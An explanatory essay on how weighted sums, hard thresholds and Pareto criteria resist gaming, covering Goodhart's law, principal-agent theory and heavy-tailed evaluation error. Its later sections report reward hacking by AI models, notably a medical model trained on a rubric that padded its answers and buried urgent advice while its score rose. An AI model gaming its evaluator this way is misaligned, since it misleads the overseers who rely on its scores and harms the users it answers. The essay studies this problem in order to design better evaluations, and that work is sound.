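# Weighted sums, hard thresholds and Pareto criteria: which ways of judging a deliverable resist gaming

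## What is being judged, and what rules can turn several criteria into one verdict?

Multi-criteria evaluation means judging one piece of work against several requirements and reducing the results to a single decision. Public buyers do this when they score tenders, teachers when they mark essays, and AI developers when they grade a model's answers to train it. The work being judged is called the deliverable, and it might be a website, a report or an AI model's answer. A provider produces it for a client, who orders it and pays for it. Each requirement is a criterion, and a rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights.

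Disputes arise because a deliverable can be good in some respects and bad in others. *RFC: Procedure Manifests*, a 2026 request for comments on a forum for Ethereum blockchain developers, describes a website that is delivered on time but falls short of its specification in ways that are not obvious. The client objects, and the provider answers that the site is, on the whole, what the client ordered. If they agreed on criteria before the work began, they can ask an evaluator, either a person or an AI model, or a panel of evaluators to apply them. The evaluation can err by accepting work that does not meet the agreement (false acceptance) or rejecting work that does (false rejection). A provider who knows the criteria can also game them, which means getting a better verdict without supplying what the client wanted.

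### Four steps between the work and the payment

Somebody has to choose the criteria, judge the deliverable on each, combine the judgements and attach a consequence to the result. Any one of these steps can go wrong even if the other three are done well.

Any list of criteria leaves out some of what the client cares about. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's measured results, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines the effect of optimizing an incomplete measure, using a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, true value depends on a set of features of the world, a simplified measure (the proxy) counts only some of them, and resources are limited. If someone maximizes the proxy, every feature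 outside it ends at its lowest possible level, because any resources still keeping it higher could be moved to a feature that counts.

Neth's worked example has two features, x and y, whose true value is x + y, and a budget that requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best point within the budget is x = y ≈ 3.32, worth about 6.64. Someone who counts only x ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0, worth about 4.25. That is a clear loss from a starting point of (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), worth 4, so leaving out a feature does not always do harm. Neth's condition for harm is that some uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and that every state within the budget with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. An academic department that maximises its publication count probably meets this condition, since no number of papers makes up for papers without any significance. The theorem describes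 the end of a long optimisation, and a provider with a deadline may stop well before then. Wang and Huang reach a related result that does not rely on gradual drift. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), they prove that an agent optimising a finite set of measured qualities must under-invest in the unmeasured ones. No way of combining verdicts fixes this, because a missing criterion has neither a weight in a sum nor a minimum to meet.

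Judging can fail even when the list of criteria is right. An AI evaluator that cannot check outcomes may come to reward fluent writing. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures this drift by the false-pass rate, which is how often the evaluator passes work that failed. It proposes deriving the rubric from examples whose true outcomes are known. An evaluator can also be inconsistent. One commenter on the *RFC* had used an AI model as the acceptance test in a delivery contract, and found that repeat runs on the same evidence changed the verdict in about 4 percent of cases. That is one person's experience, but the changes occurred in half-met, borderline cases, which are the ones people dispute.

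Two clients with identical findings can reach opposite verdicts if they combine their judgements by different rules. The verdict then has consequences, which can undermine a sound measure even if nobody changes the measure. Manheim cites the phonics check that British schools give to young children. Researchers found it useful for spotting children at risk of reading trouble, but it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools, which gave them a reason to care about the score itself.

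### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. He argued that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular wording is Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell had noticed much the same thing, apparently earlier, when he observed that people corrupt the indicators used to make decisions about them.

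In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. Their starting model is an acceptance test in which a decision-maker, the "regulator", has a true goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores M ≥ c for some cut-off c. They analyse a single metric and say that several metrics follow similar dynamics. A total score computed from five criteria is in any case a single metric.

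*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If M is G plus random error, picking high scorers means picking lucky deliverables as well as good ones. Height correlates with basketball skill, but the best players are unlikely to be the tallest people. If quality and error are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread, a deliverable that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. That is still higher than the expected quality of one that scores 1, so this variant is mostly a reason to discount high scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on how the problem depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare. Selecting harder on the metric keeps helping when extreme quality is more common than extreme error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the benefit shrinks to nothing, and in the worst cases harder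 selection lowers the expected quality of the chosen deliverables.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who learned on ordinary days how its readings relate to storm damage will then misjudge the storm.

In the *causal* variant, the regulator acts on the metric, or on something connected with it, and so breaks the link between the metric and the goal. In an ordinary class, students who learn more tend to get higher marks. If the teacher raises everybody's marks, nobody has learned more, and the marks no longer measure learning. This can happen even if everyone correctly understood how marks and learning were related beforehand.

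*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant model the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. This sum does not include the regulator's own goal. The agent looks for anything that raises the metric, including causes the regulator had overlooked or assumed were fixed.

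*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category covers too much to be useful, and that "regressional" is hardly what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair as points about the name. The distinction between noise and an opponent is still useful to a client writing an acceptance test, because the two need different remedies. Averaging several independent measurements reduces noise, but it does little against a provider who has read the rubric and found a fault that every evaluator will miss.

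Agreeing on the criteria in advance makes that provider's task easier. A commenter on the *RFC* warned that when both sides know the full rubric, the provider can optimise against it, and may satisfy the evaluator without satisfying the intention behind the contract. Manheim lists secrecy as one defence against gaming, though it somewhat reduces trust and perceived fairness. A client who has signed the criteria together with the provider has largely given up secrecy, and must rely on the choice of criteria and the way they combine.

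### Three ways to combine the verdicts

There are n criteria, and sᵢ(x) is the score of deliverable x on criterion i. On a pass/fail criterion, a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight wᵢ and adds the results:

W(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x).

The client accepts x if W(x) ≥ T, where T is the pass mark. If the weights add up to 100 and every criterion is pass or fail, this means the failed criteria can have a total weight of at most 100 − T, whichever criteria they are. The weighted sum thus permits compensation by design, which means that success on one criterion can make up for failure on another.

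The method has long been a respected way to choose between options. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) teaches it to British civil servants and cautions that good performance on some criteria may offset poor performance on others. Offsetting is intended in that setting, because the analyst has several desirable objectives that conflict and wants a good overall balance. But a client who has ordered five specific things may never have meant to let the provider trade one for another.

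A *conjunctive rule* accepts x only if it passes every listed criterion, meaning sᵢ(x) = 1 for every i. Where scores have more than two levels, each criterion gets its own minimum tᵢ, and the rule requires sᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ for every i. Each minimum is a hard threshold, because success on other criteria cannot offset a failure to meet it. The Government Analysis Function suggests that clients can combine thresholds with addition by setting absolute minimums that eliminate some options before any scores are added, as a partial answer to cases where compensation is unacceptable.

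Under *Pareto dominance*, option x dominates option y if sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(y) for every criterion i and sⱼ(x) > sⱼ(y) for at least one criterion j. That is, x is at least as good as y on every criterion and better on at least one. The comparison needs no weights, and the civil service guide places the check for dominance before the weighting of criteria. But many pairs have no winner. If x is better on one criterion and y on another, neither dominates, however large the first difference and however trivial the second.

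### The website order

Suppose a client orders a website with five requirements, R1 to R5, and the evaluator marks each one pass or fail. The weights are 25, 20, 25, 20 and 10, and the pass mark is 80, as in the first draft of the *RFC*'s scheme for AI-judged contracts. The labels in the table are illustrative.

| Requirement | Label | Weight | Total if this alone fails | Verdict at a pass mark of 80 |
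|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Working payment | 25 | 75 | Refuse |
| R2 | Accessibility | 20 | 80 | Accept |
| R3 | Page content | 25 | 75 | Refuse |
| R4 | Security | 20 | 80 | Accept |
| R5 | Visual style | 10 | 90 | Accept |

Five pass-or-fail criteria can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns of results. A site can lose at most 20 points and still score 80, and failing any two criteria loses at least 30, the loss from failing R5 with either R2 or R4. So if a total of exactly 80 passes, the weighted sum accepts four patterns: no failures, or a failure of R2, R4 or R5 alone. If the total must exceed 80, it accepts only the site with no failures and the site that fails only on style. A contract that doesn't make clear whether exactly 80 passes therefore leaves it unclear whether the client must pay for an insecure website.

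If the passing total is 80, the client must pay for a site that takes payments, works for disabled users, carries the right text and looks good but fails its security requirement, because it scores 25 + 20 + 25 + 0 + 10 = 80. The client may refuse a secure site whose only fault is its page content, because it scores 75. Probably nobody considered which failures the weights would let through, though the client may really rank content above security. A provider who finds security expensive has good reason to work out that it can skip security and still be paid.

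The conjunctive rule accepts only one of the 32 patterns, the site that passes every criterion. It rejects a site whose only fault is its visual style, just as it rejects the insecure site.

Pareto dominance gives no verdict on a single website. It also cannot rank two sites if one fails only on security and the other fails only on style, since each passes a requirement that the other fails. The weighted sum puts the site that fails on style ahead by 90 to 80. A third site that fails on both is dominated by each of them, and a site that passes everything dominates all three. For dominance to help settle the client's complaint, somebody must first choose what to compare the delivered site with, such as the provider's previous version or a rival's offer.

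## Why does a weighted sum invite gaming?

In a weighted sum, meeting criterion i earns the provider wᵢ points. If it takes cᵢ hours, each hour earns wᵢ/cᵢ points. A provider who wants to reach the pass mark with little work therefore starts with the criterion where this ratio is highest and works down. This calculation doesn't include the client's loss from a failed criterion.

Suppose the five requirements of the website order take 8, 10, 4, 12 and 2 hours. The table lists them in the order the provider would choose them.

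| Requirement | Points | Hours | Points per hour | Points so far | Hours so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3, page content | 25 | 4 | 6.25 | 25 | 4 |
| R5, visual style | 10 | 2 | 5.00 | 35 | 6 |
| R1, working payment | 25 | 8 | 3.13 | 60 | 14 |
| R2, accessibility | 20 | 10 | 2.00 | 80 | 24 |
| R4, security | 20 | 12 | 1.67 | 100 | 36 |

Meeting every requirement takes 36 hours. If a total of exactly 80 passes, the provider can stop after 24 hours and deliver a site without security. This is the fastest way to pass, since leaving out accessibility instead would take 26 hours and leaving out style would take 34.

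Working down the list gives the minimum hours only if the provider can do part of a criterion for part of its points. At a pass mark of 70, this method still takes 24 hours and earns 80 points, but a provider who skips both style and security reaches 70 in 22 hours. All-or-nothing criteria still don't protect the client, because a provider can easily check all 32 combinations of criteria.

Removing the pass mark doesn't stop the gaming either. Suppose the client pays for each point at a rate equal to the value of 0.55 hours of the provider's time. Accessibility then earns 11 hours' worth of pay for 10 hours of work, while security earns the same pay for 12 hours of work. The provider again builds everything except security.

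*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models that developers train on rubrics. In its medical example, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns the same credit as a reminder to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model does not reliably have, while the reminder is easy to produce. The reward therefore favours easy points, though this does not prove that training will lead the model to pursue them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does report a search system whose answers became less accurate while its scores on the easier reward terms improved.

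### When going to extremes is the right answer

The provider could reply that this isn't gaming. If a point really is worth only 0.55 hours of work to the client, then 12 hours of security work is a bad purchase, and the client should be glad to go without it. Stuart Armstrong makes the best case for this view in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), using the example of a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. One reward function rewards each turn on the left, another rewards each turn on the right, and the robot's designers don't know which is correct. If the robot considers the left one slightly more probable, it maximises the weighted sum by going left and staying there forever.

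Someone who cares only about the right square, and does not yet know which function will come out as more probable, should endorse the robot's policy of letting a tiny difference in weight settle everything. The policy looks absurd, but alternating between the squares wastes turns in the middle. Armstrong concludes that people fear such extremes because they know something about their goals that the sum leaves out.

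A weighted sum may leave out diminishing returns. Suppose a provider has 13 hours to divide between two criteria that the evaluator scores by degree, e₁ hours on one and e₂ on the other. If the total is 3e₁ + 2e₂, every hour adds more points on the first criterion, so the provider does best to spend all 13 there. If the total is 3√e₁ + 2√e₂, the best split is 9 hours and 4, because at that point one more hour adds about half a point on either criterion. The linear split is also more sensitive to the weights. Raising the second weight from 2 to 3.1 moves all 13 hours to the other criterion in the linear case, but fewer than three in the square-root case.

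Under pass-or-fail criteria, a provider either finishes a criterion or abandons it instead of spreading effort in this way. Security work that is half done earns no points, and the provider gets all 20 only when it is complete.

The client's own values may have diminishing returns even if the rubric does not. A more beautiful site hardly makes up for stolen card numbers, but a linear rubric lets style offset security at the same rate no matter how much security is lost. Armstrong suggested writing the diminishing returns into the objective. A commenter objected that their exact shape is hard to infer, and that the candidate shapes with the slowest decline would dominate any average. Armstrong proposed rescaling those candidates. That answers the point about averages, but a client still has to know roughly where more style stops being worth less security.

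Abram Demski had already disputed Armstrong's general approach in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Demski's main point is that a weight sets the rate at which one goal trades against another, not the share of resources each goal gets. An optimiser that gives 50 percent weight each to making paperclips and making staples will make whichever is more efficient, rather than half of each. On a first analysis, Demski found that a goal needs more than half the total weight to be sure of getting anything. In the website order, security has a fifth of the weight and gets none of the hours.

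Armstrong replied that this holds only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key variable causes a steep loss, and the objective includes that loss, the optimiser will protect the variable. Demski agreed that further assumptions were needed, but was not sure they should be about resources. A rubric that is a plain weighted sum lacks the protection Armstrong describes, because it contains no steep losses unless somebody adds them.

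In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong separated variables that people can trade against each other from variables that are necessary or that become disastrous below some level. Getting a weight somewhat wrong usually does limited damage, but treating a necessary variable as tradeable can lose almost everything. Armstrong still prefers a carefully built weighted mixture to maximising the worst score, and argues that any reason for caution can go into the mixture. A rule based only on the worst score may sacrifice any amount elsewhere for a minute chance of improving it. A commenter answered with the example of an opponent who chooses where to lay landmines along a route. Averaging over possible positions fails there because the opponent picks the most harmful ones, and a provider who has read the weights is more like that opponent than like chance.

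### Work that the evaluator cannot measure

So far every quality that matters to the client has been on the list. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic account of what happens when some are not. In their model an agent chooses how much effort t₁, …, tₙ to put into each of several tasks, at a personal cost C(t). The efforts produce a benefit B(t) for the principal, who sees only noisy signals of them and pays a wage

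α₁x₁ + … + αₖxₖ + β,

where each x is a signal, each α is a rate of pay and β is a fixed amount. Apart from the fixed amount, this wage is a weighted sum. If each signal tracks one task, the agent works on each until the rate of pay equals the personal cost of a little more effort.

Their leading example is paying teachers by test results. Basic skills show up in tests, while curiosity and creative thinking do not. If the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's attention, a higher rate for test results draws effort away from the rest. The only way to encourage the unmeasured teaching is to pay less for the measured kind. The best rate is

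α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one raises the cost of more effort on the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how much effort on each task raises the cost of more effort on that same task, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the signal. Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1 and tests measure basic skills perfectly, so that σ² = 0. The best rate is then 1 if the tasks do not compete (C₁₂ = 0), 0.5 if C₁₂ = 0.5, and 0 if they are perfect substitutes (C₁₂ = 1). So the best weight on a measure of one task can be zero even when the measure is perfect. If the tasks help each other, so that C₁₂ is negative, the best rate is above 1.

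Some of a home contractor's work is measurable, such as finishing on time, and some is not, such as attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless to the homeowner without the unmeasurable part, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a contractor who does not mind risk, because any bonus for punctuality moves all effort to punctuality.

This assumes that the contractor enjoys working, up to a limit, and within that limit will divide the time as the homeowner asks. Clients should check that assumption before they copy the contract, because a web agency that counts its hours may do as little as possible for a flat fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom do cite evidence that fits the broader claim that incentives are weaker where performance is harder to measure. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent representatives,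 where individual sales were hard to measure. Home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctuality, although delays are common, whereas commercial construction contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality, but they acknowledge that homeowners' frequent design changes could also plausibly explain it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. Their agent gives weight λ to the evaluator's score and 1 − λ to what the principal wants. A measured quality therefore has the effective weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the evaluation and w is its true weight. An unmeasured quality has only (1 − λ)w, so, given diminishing returns, the agent under-invests in it. The agent can also under-invest in a measured quality if r is less than w.

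The distortion may be inevitable in their model, but it need not be large. For example, a deliverable might have three equally important qualities with square-root returns, two of which the evaluator measures at their true weight. If λ is one half, the unmeasured quality gets a ninth of the effort instead of the ideal third, but total value falls by only about 4 percent. If the agent cares only about the score, the unmeasured quality gets no effort and the loss is about 18 percent. If the client can't do without that quality, as in the contractor example, all the value is lost.

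### Attributes missing from the sum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which Neth's example of x and y illustrated, divides up the state of the world rather than effort, as the multitask model does. Their paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, shows that uncounted attributes fall to their minimum under a few assumptions. It assumes that raising any attribute uses more of a fixed budget, that raising any counted attribute raises the proxy, and that the optimiser settles where the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

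Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers want to maximize the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If no value can go below zero, the best state has each at 5, for a total of 20. If the designers maximize only revenue and engagement quality, those two each reach about 7.1 and the other two end at zero, for a total of 14.1.

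Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising an incomplete proxy can push true utility arbitrarily low if two further conditions hold. Some attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough, and going far in any direction must make the state either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in each attribute help to satisfy the second condition, so the same property that spreads effort among the listed criteria also makes it harmful to leave one out.

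Neth objects that the theorem's assumptions are too strong. They exclude any utility function with a worst possible value, yet a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem also doesn't show that utility falls in any actual case, since the uncounted attributes may reach their minimum first. Both criticisms are right, but the weaker result, that uncounted attributes fall to their minimum, still holds. This is the relevant result for a website, because a failed website can do its client only limited harm.

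How far the provider can optimise the score matters too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect proxy does worse than one with no information about the goal, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. If the agent's capability is limited tightly enough, then for any given amount of information, some proxy carrying that much improves on the present state. Most providers have tight limits on their hours and money.

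Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies: holding the uncounted attributes fixed, and letting the human revise the proxy at regular intervals. A client could try the second by splitting a project into stages and changing the criteria between them. Neth points out that to choose the right criteria at each stage, the client would have to measure the attributes that were left out because nobody could measure them.

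### Lucky errors and heavy tails

Even if every quality is on the list, the evaluator might misjudge some of them. Each score is then the true quality plus an error, sᵢ = qᵢ + εᵢ, and the total is the true weighted quality plus w₁ε₁ + … + wₙεₙ.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a weighted sum ranks the worst output first. An AI system can produce three outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A second, irrelevant score rates them 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Giving 60 percent of the weight to quality and 40 percent to the irrelevant score yields totals of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The system ordinarily produces the third output only 2 percent of the time, and across its ordinary outputs the total rises with quality, so someone who validated the sum on a random sample would probably approve it.

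*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error that adds the same constant to every score changes no ranking. But it can change a verdict at a pass mark. If the pass mark is 80, an evaluator who scores every site ten points too high accepts one that deserves 70.

Random error causes trouble when somebody picks the best of several totals. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the winner's measured advantage overstates its true one. With fresh evaluations of each candidate it is

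(1 − h²)σκ.

Here h² is the share of the variation in measured totals that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of those totals, and κ is the expected value of the highest of several draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each option compared. Suppose a client compares ten sites whose totals have a standard deviation of 10, and half the variation is noise. For ten draws κ is about 1.54, so the winner scores about 15 points above the average. It is still the best choice, but it is really only about 8 points better than the average.

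When most candidates are poor, the bias is worse among the accepted ones. If a site deserves 70 and the evaluator's total has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, the site passes a threshold of 80 about 16 percent of the time. When it passes, its total is about 15 points too high on average.

The damage also depends on how common extreme errors are, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* explains. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with the normal distribution, which has light tails. If a normal variable is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is at least 5 above is under 1 percent. Extremes are so rare that a very high total most plausibly combines some luck with some real quality. If a heavy-tailed variable exceeds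 x with probability 1/x², the chance that it exceeds 5 given that it exceeds 4 is 64 percent. A very high total is then more likely to come from one huge error than from several moderate contributions.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formalizes this in two theorems about a total made up of true value plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, then as the required total rises, the expected true value of what passes eventually falls back to the average of all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, raising the required total increases expected true value without limit. In a sum of five criteria, a heavy-tailed error on just one is enough to produce the first result, so four careful evaluations do not help if the fifth is,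 say, an uncapped speed test that occasionally returns an enormous number.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, AI systems that score other models' answers, and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. A pass-or-fail rubric is bounded, since an error on security can add at most 20 points, though that is still enough to get a bad site accepted. Heavy tails are therefore a danger mainly for criteria with open-ended scores, and capping those scores is an easy precaution.

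Both theorems assume that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems untrue in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If value and error are both normal and value varies more, selecting on the total keeps raising expected value, however the two are related. The correlation between total and value still fades to zero among the highest scorers, a combination they call benign. They also construct a case where the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to accompany low value. Harder selection then drives expected value towards zero, its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random. In that example, an error with a lighter, though still heavy, tail makes value fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the effect of selection.

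A provider who games the rubric may create this link between error and low quality, because making a site look accessible to an automated checker leaves less time to make it actually accessible.

### Which failures come from the sum

Any aggregation rule uses only the recorded scores, so it must treat two deliverables with the same scores alike, and a provider who wants to save money will supply the cheaper one. Different deliverables can get the same scores when a criterion is omitted or misjudged. If the client's list omits maintainable code, a site with tangled code and a site with clean code receive the same five scores. A secure site and an insecure one also receive the same scores if the evaluator passes any site that displays a padlock.

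The theorem about uncounted attributes assumes a proxy that keeps rising with every counted attribute. A conjunctive rule doesn't meet that assumption, because a deliverable that passes can't score any higher. Under such a rule, a provider has no reason to move effort from the code to the payment page once the page is good enough to pass. But hours still cost money, so the provider has a strong reason to spend fewer of them on the code and keep the savings.

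Compensation is different because the evaluator records the fault. The 24-hour website correctly gets zero for security, while a site that meets every requirement gets 20 points. Their totals are 80 and 100, and both pass. Adding the scores makes the security fault irrelevant to the verdict. A rule that applied to the security score separately could reject the site without any better measurement.

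In practice the failures combine. An open-ended speed score with a heavy-tailed error is a fault of measurement, but addition lets that error outweigh failures on the other four criteria. The website order is a milder case. If the provider can pass the security check by adding a padlock image, it gets 20 unearned points and can skip accessibility too. It still scores 80 by completing only page content, style and payment, which take 14 hours. Under a conjunctive rule, the padlock would still pass as security, but the provider would have to meet the other four requirements, which take 24 hours.

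## Does changing only the aggregation rule change what a model learns?

The argument against the weighted sum has so far rested on what a provider would gain by exploiting it. Researchers can test that argument by training copies of one AI model on the same criteria, changing only the aggregation rule, and comparing the results. The model stands in for the provider. Over many thousands of attempts, training shifts it towards whatever scored well, even though it doesn't calculate points per hour.

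### How a rubric trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making outputs that earned a high reward more likely. This is simplest when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers can give each question its own rubric and use the rubric score as the reward.

In a typical set-up, the model writes several answers to one question. A second AI model, the evaluator (usually called the judge in this literature), marks each criterion as met or unmet for each answer, and a program combines the marks. The standard formula in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) is the same weighted sum that scored the website order. Developers often divide it by the total of the positive weights so that the reward runs from 0 to 1. The training algorithm then compares each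 answer's reward with the average for that question, and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every answer to a question gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 5 points for each of five minor reminders. An answer with the emergency advice and one reminder earns 15 of 35 points, a reward of 0.43. An answer with all five reminders and no emergency advice earns 25 points, a reward of 0.71. If these are the only two answers, training makes the second more likely. This would be reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward in ways that don't serve the intended goal or that harm it.

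### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* looked for this effect in Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. It trained the model on medical questions with roughly 30 criteria each, using eight answers per question and 64 questions per step for 300 steps, or about 150,000 answers in all. It then tested the model on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations, and scored the answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each individual question, the kind of rubric used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

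Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Unless noted, results for trained models here and below are averages over three training runs. In a version of the model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved the model every 50 steps, they found that most of the drop came early. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and ended at 23.8.

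The answers also grew about fourfold, from 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one test case, the user writes only, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case. The first is to avoid a wordy or indirect referral that could distract the user from seeking care. The second is to ask for the facts that decide whether this is an emergency, or else to give advice for each likely situation.

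Two AI evaluators that compared answers without seeing any rubric preferred the untrained model, in 66 percent and 94 percent of the pairs where they gave a clear and consistent preference. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that training had worked.

### What earns points before any training

One of the training rubrics shows how such a model could go wrong. It grades replies to a user who reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, using 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, while stating that the pain came after a car accident, which the user has already said, is worth 8.

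To measure this incentive directly, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Adding the name of a relevant item, with no analysis of it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer while keeping its meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so of these edits only naming a relevant item had an effect clearly larger than the noise. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its most important advice and names one more item gains about 6 points.

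### The same criteria in groups

The researchers then had an AI model sort each question's criteria into two to five groups. The accident question has four groups, covering emergency recognition, possible causes, the expected tests and clear communication. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if the evaluator finds that it meets every criterion in the group.

They tried this grouping in two forms. The first kept the exact wording of every criterion. In the full method, called ProRubric, the AI model also rewrote each group as a short description and added a failure clause, a condition that voids the group no matter what else the answer contains. For emergency recognition, one such condition is presenting the situation as non-urgent. A third version used no groups, and the evaluator read the original list as a whole and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10.

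| What the 4B medical model trained on | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in all-must-hold groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
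| Full method with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| Full method without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Full method with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Training with the weighted sum lowered the model's appropriateness score by 28.1 points. Grouping the same words recovered 8.9 of those points, about a third, and scoring the list as a whole recovered 10.7. Coverage also rose in both cases, so these models did not do better merely by learning less.

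Answer length seems to explain little of the gain in appropriateness, even though long answers bury advice. Halving the length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. The version with partial credit gave answers almost as long as those of the model trained on the sum, yet scored 10 points higher. When the full method and the sum had the same limit of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), an evaluator that saw no rubric preferred the full method in 83 percent of the pairs of medical answers where it chose a winner.

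The researchers also tried a penalty that keeps a model close to its untrained version. At the strongest setting, the model trained on the sum recovered to 49.3 on appropriateness, but with a coverage of 28.4 it had learned little. A moderate penalty separated the two rewards more clearly than no penalty did. With it, the full method scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, and the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. The researchers had set two tests in advance, which required the full method to lead by at least 10 points at the weakest penalty and at least 5 at the strongest. It passed the first with a lead of 11.1 points and failed the second with a lead of 4.3.

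Repeating the edits under the new rewards suggests why grouping helped. Naming an item had previously raised the reward by 7.3 points, but under word-for-word grouping it lowered the reward by 0.3. An unnecessary test lowered the reward by 5.8 points under the full method. But deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points under word-for-word grouping and 2.2 under the full method. Grouping removed much of the reward for padding but did little to increase the penalty for leaving out what matters. The penalty probably stayed small because the untrained model already failed most groups, and once an answer has failed a group, further omissions in that group don't lower its reward.

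### How much of the loss comes from the sum?

None of the alternative rewards restored appropriateness to its original level. The full method ended 17 points below the untrained model, and the two evaluators that saw no rubric disagreed about which of these two models was better. The researchers point out that the reward is still summed across groups. A model can no longer trade off 30 separate criteria against each other, but it can trade off two to five groups, and adding material is still rewarded.

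A model trained only to copy ready-made answers from the same rubric dataset did better on both medical measures, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as the full method. Its accuracy fell on some tests outside that training, including by 12 points on graduate-level science questions in the larger model. The training data is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the problem, but a developer who cares only about medical answers might do best without a rubric reward.

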